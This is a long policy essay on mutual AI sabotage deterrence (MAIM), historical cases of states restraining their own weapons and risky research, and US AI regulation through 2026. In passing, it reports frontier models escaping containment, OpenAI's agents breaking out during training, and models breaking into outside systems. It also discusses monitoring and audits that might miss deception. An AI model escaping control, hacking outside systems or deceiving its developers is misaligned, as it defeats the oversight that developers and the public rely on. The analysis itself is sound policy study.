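Delaney estimates the probability of each step in a scenario where the United States leads in AI and China makes the threats. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then act strongly enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a threat can be fairly credible at every step and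 still probably fail.

### Could a state hide its project or protect it?

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might escape the threat by putting its data centers underground, spreading training over many sites, or rebuilding what an attack destroyed. They add that even an open project may be hard for outsiders to judge.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting an AI project from sabotage would be very difficult with the technology of 2025. Frontier data centers contained billions of dollars' worth of hardware and gave off so much heat that they were hard to build underground. Most laboratories had poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that tried to fix all of these weaknesses would fall behind in the race while it did.

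This is a good answer as long as states can still sabotage each other's projects. The reader who defended MAIM agreed that poor visibility and uncertain attacks make it less stable than nuclear deterrence, and wanted states to deliberately preserve their mutual vulnerability, for instance by threatening to attack any large underground data center. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles will be left, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable.

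Leaving a project open to sabotage also conflicts with other safety measures. Delaney suggests that a supporter of MAIM might favor stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without bombs. But weaker security also helps thieves copy a model and may help a runaway system escape. A government that feared losing control would therefore want to tighten security at its laboratories, and its rivals might take this as preparation for a race.

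Drawing on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, Wildeford and Delaney also object that victims may not know who attacked them and may be unable to hit back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems matter for a system based on retaliation, whereas MAIM is based on stopping a project before it succeeds. An anonymous attack can do that as well as an open one. The reply is mostly right, but it is hard to reconcile with their idea that a rival learns from early attacks that it has crossed a line, because a state that doesn't know who cut the power to its data center, or whether it was an accident, won't learn what to stop doing.

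### Where is the line?

AI improves in small steps, which are harder to recognize than a nuclear launch. Wildeford and Delaney suspect that a state could approach superintelligence so gradually that its rival would never find the right moment to act.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, in which AIs build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this means fully autonomous research, not people doing research with AI's help. The definition is clear enough but hard to apply from outside, because the same chips in the same building could be doing either kind of work, and the difference lies in how much people still direct it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a feedback loop have arguably begun, now that AI agents do much of the programming in AI development. A rival would need good spies or inspectors to know when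 a laboratory had moved from assisted to fully autonomous research.

The timing is also disputed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that with better transparency states could agree to draw the line earlier.

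They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. No one knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. But a state gives up little by staying well away from that threshold, while a laboratory that stayed well away from automated AI research would give up much of what makes it competitive. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to go as close to the line as they can.

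### Who is supposed to stop?

The logic of MAIM applies to every state. In their TIME article, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to threaten an American project just as the United States would threaten theirs. Yet they do not ask the United States to stop its own project at the line. They advise Washington to announce that rival projects will provoke retaliation, improve its ability to carry out cyberattacks, tighten export controls on chips, and make more chips at home.

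The paper is less one-sided. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence and consider a recursion ill-advised for now. But they end by envisaging a slow recursion under human supervision, so even their opposition to recursion is temporary. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action partly "to ensure U.S. leadership".

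The first developer to start a recursion could well be American. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI on what it might bring. If Washington believed that a recursion justified sabotage, it would have good reason to forbid its own companies to start one. The reply recommends transparency and verification among states, but not a domestic ban.

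The United States could also refuse to give in. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centers, and hides its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed lines, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. In this case, the threat of sabotage would make the race more secretive.

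Researchers at RAND have looked for ways to maintain stability without threatening sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough without going to war, but it aims to avoid disrupting American progress. This plan may well make war less likely, but it would do little to slow the American project.

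### Telling a threatened government from a frightened one

The threat of sabotage restrains a state only in projects its rival can detect and attack. Delaney suggests that if Washington expected that China would attack and that it would back down itself, its best strategy might be not to race "visibly". A government that feared its own AI would want its secret projects to be safe too. So rules that also cover classified work, which rivals may never discover, are better evidence of that fear than a halt at a well-known data center.

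Official explanations may not reveal much about why a state held back. Delaney also points out that the United States could back down under Chinese pressure and say it was acting on its own safety worries. This would be easier to defend at home than admitting it had given in to a threat.

So far there has been little restraint to explain. No American or Chinese government statement from 2025 or 2026 is known to adopt MAIM or to reject it by name. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate hearing that spring, "We absolutely have to stay ahead", but he was talking about military uses such as targeting. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as claiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", shares MAIM's premise that winning at AI would be decisive, but his claim includes nothing about holding back.

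Chinese officials have come closer to voicing both fears. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) writes that China's state security minister wrote in September 2026 that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, while the country's internet regulator warned of frontier models escaping the closed environments meant to contain them. As Gunitsky describes them, neither warning came with a threat to sabotage anyone's project. Both governments may have secret plans for sabotage, but these can deter a rival only if it knows or suspects they exist.

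## Have states held back their own dangerous technologies before?

If the arithmetic above is right, a frightened government should readily take precautions that sacrifice little, but should stop work altogether only if it loses little by stopping or expects its rival to stop too. Five precedents from the 1940s to the present, in which governments had reason to fear their own technologies, mostly fit this pattern. Only some of them involved a fear that the technology itself would run out of control.

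### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei, and if fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the problem to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the Manhattan Project's theoretical division.

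Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was alarmed that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. He later said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had come out above about three in a million. But Compton's comparison overlooked that a German bomb could ignite the air if an American one could, so American restraint would have saved nobody unless Germany also held back.

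The physicists responded to the fear with calculations, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out in LA-602, a Los Alamos report of August 1946. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy that the patch would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. At the temperature where the two were closest, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating air that much would take a bomb far bigger than any then planned, and even then a further loss of energy would stop the reaction. They still called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

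By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. The scientists had been satisfied with earlier calculations before the first test, in July 1945, and nobody delayed the test to improve them. James Conant, another of the project's leaders, saw a flash that lasted longer than expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. That October Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the 1945 conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Two physicists at the Livermore laboratory finally showed in 1979 that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

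Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who later wrote about the episode, found no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian leaders about the danger. There is therefore little basis for saying that the state made a decision. The people building the bomb checked their own work, which took some physicists' time, and nobody outside the project was in a position to disagree with them.

### Why did Nixon give up biological weapons?

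On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) committed the United States to giving up both lethal and incapacitating germs and keeping only defensive research. Researchers could still study "offensive aspects" of germs if they needed to know what to defend against. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970, and the government destroyed its stockpile over the next three years.

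Internal papers contain more ordinary reasons for Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons than the fear of losing control that he seemed to express in public. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The documents collected in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) show that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a policy review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism, which the Vietnam War had made worse. The biologist Matthew Meselson sent Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Nixon's science adviser wanted wide publicity for any renunciation, and the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon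 Johnson could not have achieved it.

The choice of weapons also does not fit a fear of epidemics very well. Most of the germs in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not readily spread from person to person, and toxins cannot reproduce. The same memorandum kept chemical weapons for retaliation and exempted tear gas and herbicides, both of which American forces were using in Vietnam. Nixon seems to have given up the weapons the armed forces could most easily do without.

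*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the biological weapons program just when 25 years of effort had finally succeeded. But a country with thousands of nuclear warheads had little need for germ weapons, and some reason not to show poorer countries that they worked. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research.

The renunciation was also incomplete. Hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had violated Nixon's ban by keeping a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax.

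### How the Soviet Union responded

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, which the Soviet Union opposed at first but accepted in 1971. Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the ban on research and the on-site inspections from the British draft. More than 100 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975.

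At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons program. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and could have started producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Western governments got firm evidence of it only in 1989, when the director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain.

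Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the decision to six factors. A germ weapons program had existed since 1928 and had advocates. A large civilian biotechnology industry provided cover. Leading biologists, who were not particularly interested in weapons, wanted money for genetic engineering and told the Politburo that the country had to respond to American work. The armed forces were inclined to acquire any new technology that appeared in the West, and the General Staff thought that germs might tip the balance in a war with the United States or China. Finally, the program had a good chance of staying secret.

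Soviet leaders had some reason to believe that the Americans were cheating. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army, without the rest of the government knowing, used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American program was continuing. They stopped by mid-1971, before the convention was signed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a book described in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggest that this deception may have led the Soviets to produce far more anthrax. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it did not affect the decision to violate the convention, and it does not appear in the Central Committee papers that have come to light. Both could be true, because the deception may have shaped one part of a program that Moscow would have expanded anyway. The National Security Archive also mentions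 the CIA's secret stocks as a likely motive, but these became public four years after the decision.

In hindsight, American restraint did the United States little harm, even though the Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale. Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union could deliver its biological weapons to the continental United States, apart from Alaska, but Europe and China were in danger.

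### Pausing research on more dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In 2011 two groups of scientists made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a long argument over whether such work was worth the risk. Then in the summer of 2014 one US government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers at another found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious.

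The pause arose from a fear that American scientists might start a pandemic by accident. It affected about twenty projects, several of which officials soon exempted, and ended in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. Other governments did not adopt matching pauses, and laboratories abroad kept modifying coronaviruses. The pause delayed a small field of American research by a few years.

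In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, which some critics thought too weak because it set up no independent agency to review proposals (Zimmer and Anthes, 2025). It would have taken effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), in which he also criticized the policy's "insufficient levels of oversight". Much of the pressure for the order came from people who believe that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, so a suspected accident in a rival country helped bring about restrictions at home.

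The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They missed the deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told the magazine *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

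The U.S. government finally issued the new rules in July 2026, in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Federal agencies may no longer fund work that makes germs more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as by helping them spread or evade vaccines, if the work could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects before they get money. Scientists who find that their work falls under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours, or they may lose federal funding for up to five years.

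These are strict rules for a state to impose on its own researchers, and under the policy, such work should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". But they have large gaps. The U.S. government acknowledges that it needs a new law to stop privately funded research, and it only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures. Scientists may still design dangerous germs on a computer unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Agencies have until January 2027 to write detailed guidance, though the executive order's suspension of risky research remains in force until the new system is ready.

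### Locks on nuclear weapons

In December 1960 members of Congress touring NATO bases found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by a lone American sentry. Allied pilots, or anyone who overpowered the sentry, might have been able to use them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in National Security Action Memorandum 160. These locks, which engineers called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which higher authorities can withhold.

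The government feared what people might do with its own weapons, whether a thief, a disloyal ally or an officer acting alone. The risk of an accidental explosion was closer to something running out of control, but the remedy was again better engineering. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode. A 1969 review, since declassified, concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

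Washington did not respond to either danger by building fewer weapons. The American stockpile grew from about 25,500 warheads in 1962 to more than 31,000 in 1967. The locks probably even made it easier to keep thousands of weapons in Europe, since they addressed the main objection to doing so. Making a project safer can therefore also speed it up.

The armed forces worried mainly that code locks on nuclear weapons would stop them firing in a war if the code was missing. The Navy's missile submarines went without such locks throughout the Cold War. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said the Air Force set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies this. American officials spoke publicly about the locks, partly hoping Moscow would copy them, and the Soviet Union did build its own. This kind of restraint is the easiest to reciprocate because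 a rival loses nothing by making its own weapons harder to steal.

### Nineteen months without a Soviet nuclear test

On August 6, 1985, forty years after the bombing of Hiroshima, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He feared the arms race and the war it might lead to. He also wanted to relieve a weak economy and put political pressure on President Reagan, whose plans for missile defense worried Moscow.

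Reagan refused to join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear testing. American officials said that they needed tests to develop new warheads and keep the old ones reliable, and that the Soviets had just finished a busy round of their own. They also remembered the informal moratorium of 1958 to 1961, which the Soviets had ended with a series of very large tests. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during Gorbachev's moratorium.

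Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, once in his televised address on the Chernobyl disaster. He also let American scientists from a private environmental group set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site, which helped show that outsiders could check a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after the first American test of the year, and quickly caught up, with more than 20 explosions by December. The United States stopped testing only in 1992, when Congress imposed a moratorium after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

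Gorbachev was much less forthcoming about biological weapons. Politburo papers cited by Leitenberg prove that he knew about the illegal program. Officials began discussing the program in November 1986, during the test moratorium, and proposed destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program. In 1990 and 1991, American and British leaders pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it, without success. Secrecy may explain much of the difference, because other countries could see that the Soviet Union had stopped testing bombs but would not have given it credit for closing laboratories it denied having.

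### When did states hold themselves back?

| Precedent | What people feared | What the state did to its own work | Did a rival do the same? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–46 | A reaction that would burn the air | Scientists calculated the risk; no delay | Does not apply | Some physicists' time |
| US biological weapons, 1969–75 | Public criticism; in Nixon's words, also epidemics | Ended the weapons program and destroyed stocks | The Soviet Union signed a ban, then broke it | A working weapon of little use to a nuclear power |
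| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 and since 2025 | Escape of a more dangerous virus | Stopped federal funding | No matching pauses | Delays in a small field |
| Locks on nuclear weapons, from 1962 | Use without authority | Ordered locks | The Soviet Union built its own | Modest expense; possible delay in firing |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985–87 | The arms race and nuclear war | Stopped testing for almost 19 months | Not until 1992 | Delays in warhead development |

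Atmospheric ignition and the escape of a virus are the clear cases of loss of control, since either could have spread around the world without anyone intending it. Nixon's decision is a doubtful case, because he spoke of uncontrollable weapons but mostly had other motives. The locks and the test moratorium only resemble the AI problem. AI might also pursue aims of its own or resist people's efforts to stop it, which none of these technologies could do.

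Five cases cannot prove much, particularly as all of them are famous because somebody took a danger seriously, but low military value seems to matter most for restraint. Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, the virus research had no military purpose, and a country with tens of thousands of warheads could survive a break in testing. But governments can disagree about what a technology is worth. Moscow decided that it needed better germ weapons within about two years of Washington's decision that it could do without them. The Soviet General Staff believed it was behind in the overall balance of forces, and Zilinskas thinks it saw germs as a way to surprise the Americans. This fits the theoretical finding that a hostile laggard may take risks that a leader would not.

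Precautions were easiest to adopt when they did not slow or limit a state's own weapons program. The Manhattan Project's calculation delayed nothing, and the locks did not stop any warheads from being built. These precautions show that officials or scientists were worried about their own work, but not that they would have accepted a delay.

Accidents led states to hold back only when people outside the program found out about them. The American laboratory accidents of 2014 made the news, and the funding pause followed within months. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet germ warfare institute unknowingly caught plague and traveled to Moscow, where he infected two other people, and all three died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake and let it continue. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed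 the deaths on bad meat and kept the program going.

The absence of a close rival was neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. By the end of 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb, yet work on the American one continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. Nixon and Gorbachev, however, both held back during the Cold War. A rival seems to rule out restraint mainly when the technology looks decisive. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US government's scientific advisers recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, but in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

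In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) credits the Truman administration with striking self-restraint in the late 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The administration showed restraint in how it used this advantage, as Patell and Guest recommend for AI, but the United States kept building bombs.

### Is AI too different for the precedents to apply?

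In all five cases the government paid for or owned the work, so it could hold the work back by changing its own orders or budget. AI companies may spend up to $9 trillion over five years, according to estimates that Ferguson cites, so a funding pause like that of 2014 would barely affect them. Nobody expected to make a fortune from germ weapons or nuclear tests, whereas AI companies have investors to satisfy and money to spend on politics. According to Ferguson, a political action committee backed by an OpenAI co-founder and a venture capital firm argues that AI rules would help China overtake the United States. Soviet biologists, who had far less money behind them, won support for genetic engineering with much the same argument.

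AI also advances faster than governments are used to. Nixon's review of biological weapons took six months, and the Trump administration took more than fourteen months to replace the policy on dangerous viruses. Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimates others will match Mythos, its hacking-capable model, within 6 to 18 months. Officials working at their usual pace might finish a rule for the most dangerous models just as such models become common.

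Governments have often restrained valuable private industries. Ferguson gives aviation, securities trading and nuclear power as examples. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a new body that set safety standards for the industry. In Ferguson's view, politicians overreacted to a few nuclear accidents, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5% in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. The detailed rules on viruses took more than a year, but the 2014 pause and the 2025 suspension were simple orders.

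This reply shows that governments can restrain a valuable private technology, but not that they will do so during a race. Nobody thought that building the most nuclear power stations would let a country dominate the world. Governments were much less cautious when the same physics offered a military advantage, and today there are about 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors. No state in the five precedents, acting alone, permanently gave up a technology that it believed would decide its contest with a rival, and many American officials believe AI will decide theirs.

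Ferguson hopes instead for an agreement between the two powers. He notes that the Soviets were not ready to limit their strategic weapons in the Cold War until they had caught up, but he argues that China has reason to negotiate now because being behind leaves it open to an American attack. The history of germ weapons is a reason for some caution about this argument. In 1972 the Soviet Union also thought it was behind, and it signed a ban that it was already planning to break. A similar AI program would probably be harder to hide because of its data centers, but an agreement on AI would still need the inspections that Washington and Moscow took out of the biological convention.

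## What has the United States required of its own AI developers?

Private companies build America's frontier models, so Washington cannot restrain them by changing its own orders and budgets, as Nixon did with biological weapons. It has to impose requirements on the companies or persuade them, and since 2023 it has mostly relied on persuasion. The only general duty a president has placed on frontier developers, a reporting requirement, lasted less than fifteen months. By December 2026, the only binding safety laws written for frontier models were state laws, which the White House was trying to override.

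### Biden's reporting duty and its repeal

President Joe Biden signed the first federal rules for frontier developers in October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required companies training very large models to tell the government about the training, how they protected the models from theft, and how the models performed in safety tests. The rules covered models trained with over 10^26 calculations, more than any publicly known model had used by then, or over 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Biden used the Defense Production Act to make the reporting mandatory.

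Biden's order dealt with loss of control more directly than any executive order since. It counted a model as potentially dangerous if the model could help people make weapons, help them hack, or escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Companies also had to report any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. The provisions on oversight and replication would matter even if no person ever misused AI, so they are evidence that someone in the White House feared losing control. But the order reached only the second step of the scale, since a company that reported alarming results could keep training.

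Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later, he ordered officials to identify what agencies had done under it and undo the parts that got in the way of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

The same order led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science program describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up American AI, build its infrastructure and lead abroad. None of them puts a safety duty on frontier developers. The plan concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, and it recommends research on understanding and controlling models, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems they can't predict. The research is therefore partly meant to allow wider use of AI. Federal evaluators would also test frontier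 models for national security risks, but companies' participation would be voluntary.

### The binding rules come from the states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

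California's SB 53 covers loss of control as well as misuse. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

California's law is still a disclosure law, on the second step. Each company writes its own framework, and the state has no power under the law to stop a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company like OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Companies must report critical incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it kills or injures someone, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would not have qualified on that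 ground. It might have qualified under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

Legislators in both California and New York had wanted stricter rules. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with provisions close to those of SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the ban but still requires safety frameworks and the reporting of incidents within 72 hours.

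The White House and its allies in Congress opposed even these rules. In the summer of 2025 Republican leaders tried to pass a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defense bill, failed that December.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He justified this by citing the country's race with its adversaries. He also asked for legislation to override state AI laws, with an exemption for child safety laws but not for laws on catastrophic risk.

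An executive order cannot cancel a state law; only an act of Congress or a court ruling can. The administration has asked Congress for such an act. Its proposal, listed in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. Congress has not enacted it. If it did, frontier developers would lose their only binding safety duties, and the proposal offers little to replace them.

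### The order of June 2, 2026

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called Trump's order of June 2, 2026 "a marked change from his largely hands-off approach to AI". Over the previous several months, models had become much better at finding flaws in software.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) places firm duties only on the government. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen their own cyber defenses and to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies could share and fix software vulnerabilities. Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model" and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days.

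In the text, the government's period of access comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who might have it for some time before the public does. News reports usually describe the period as a month of access before public release, so the government could see a model earlier than they suggest, though only if the developer agrees.

The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition even if it was excellent at deceiving its developers or could design a biological virus.

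Officials cannot use the order to block a model. Trump ruled out any reading of the framework that would authorize mandatory licensing or approval for developing or releasing models.

The order contains nothing specific about loss of control either. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents. Prosecutors would have trouble applying this to an agent that broke into a computer without being asked to. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced AI tools, including the covered models in some cases. That makes sense if the danger is a hacker with a powerful model, because a hospital then needs a powerful model too, but it would be a strange response to a fear that the models could slip out of control.

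Trump's June order asks AI developers for access to their models and tests the models for hacking ability, whereas Biden's order required developers to submit reports and asked about self-replication. PPC Land, a marketing news site, overstated the similarity when it called the logic of the June order "structurally identical" to Biden's because both let the government see powerful models before the public does.

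The June order was also weaker than its draft. An earlier version asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump to argue against the order, saying it would hold back innovation and weaken the country's position against China.

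So fear of the rival helped to weaken even a voluntary measure that would hardly have affected the race. A company can train its next model while officials test the last one, so 90 days of access would have delayed revenue much more than research. By the earlier arithmetic, a worried government should demand this kind of precaution even while racing.

### Can Washington stop a model anyway?

That same month, however, the government "effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market" by placing them under export controls (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials then worked with Anthropic on security until the models could return.

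Export law gives the US government strong powers over American AI developers. Congress wrote these powers to keep technology from other countries, but the government has used them to restrain a developer at home. The Commerce Department can tell a single company that it needs a license without first writing a public rule. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check every customer's nationality may have to withdraw its product altogether.

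This is the clearest case so far of the third step in federal policy, since Anthropic could not proceed until officials were satisfied. It shows that Washington can hold back a frontier model and will do so when it is alarmed enough. In this case, though, the stated alarm was about hacking, and the controls applied to one company's models for a short time.

The episode also makes it harder to call later cooperation simply "voluntary." A few weeks afterward, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, then released it generally on July 9. Google reported on July 21 that it had given officials early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber. Neither company was legally required to cooperate, but both had just seen what could happen to a competitor's product. They may well have cooperated without that example.

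The administration finalized its testing framework in August 2026 and at first kept it private. On August 4, three days after the deadline in the June order, officials reviewed a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether the administration kept the framework secret for national security reasons or to avoid outside criticism.

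Some smaller developers had a different complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that critics saw the framework as effectively a licensing regime and warned that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

Critics called the framework both toothless and overbearing, and both complaints are reasonable. Companies can legally ignore it, but one that needs the government's goodwill, because it sells to the armed forces or fears an export order, may find it hard to refuse. Officials can therefore restrain a model whenever they choose, without ever committing to restrain dangerous ones.

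### The accord of September 29, 2026

After a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, Trump invited the heads of the industry to the White House and published a short accord. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

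This goes further in content than the June order. The companies agreed to watch for misalignment and to make sure their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". Such a rule would be useful even if no person ever misused AI. It also applies during training, which is when OpenAI's agents broke out, whereas the June framework focuses on models that are nearly ready for release.

The accord has no legal force, however. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. None of the four layers involves a government inspector. A company that broke its promise would answer to its own board, and perhaps to public opinion. The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it sets no date or condition for doing so. The accord counts as voluntary testing, the second step on the scale of restraint.

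Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This seems right, because an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work as intended, but even a perfect audit will not reveal deception if the company never intended to test for it.

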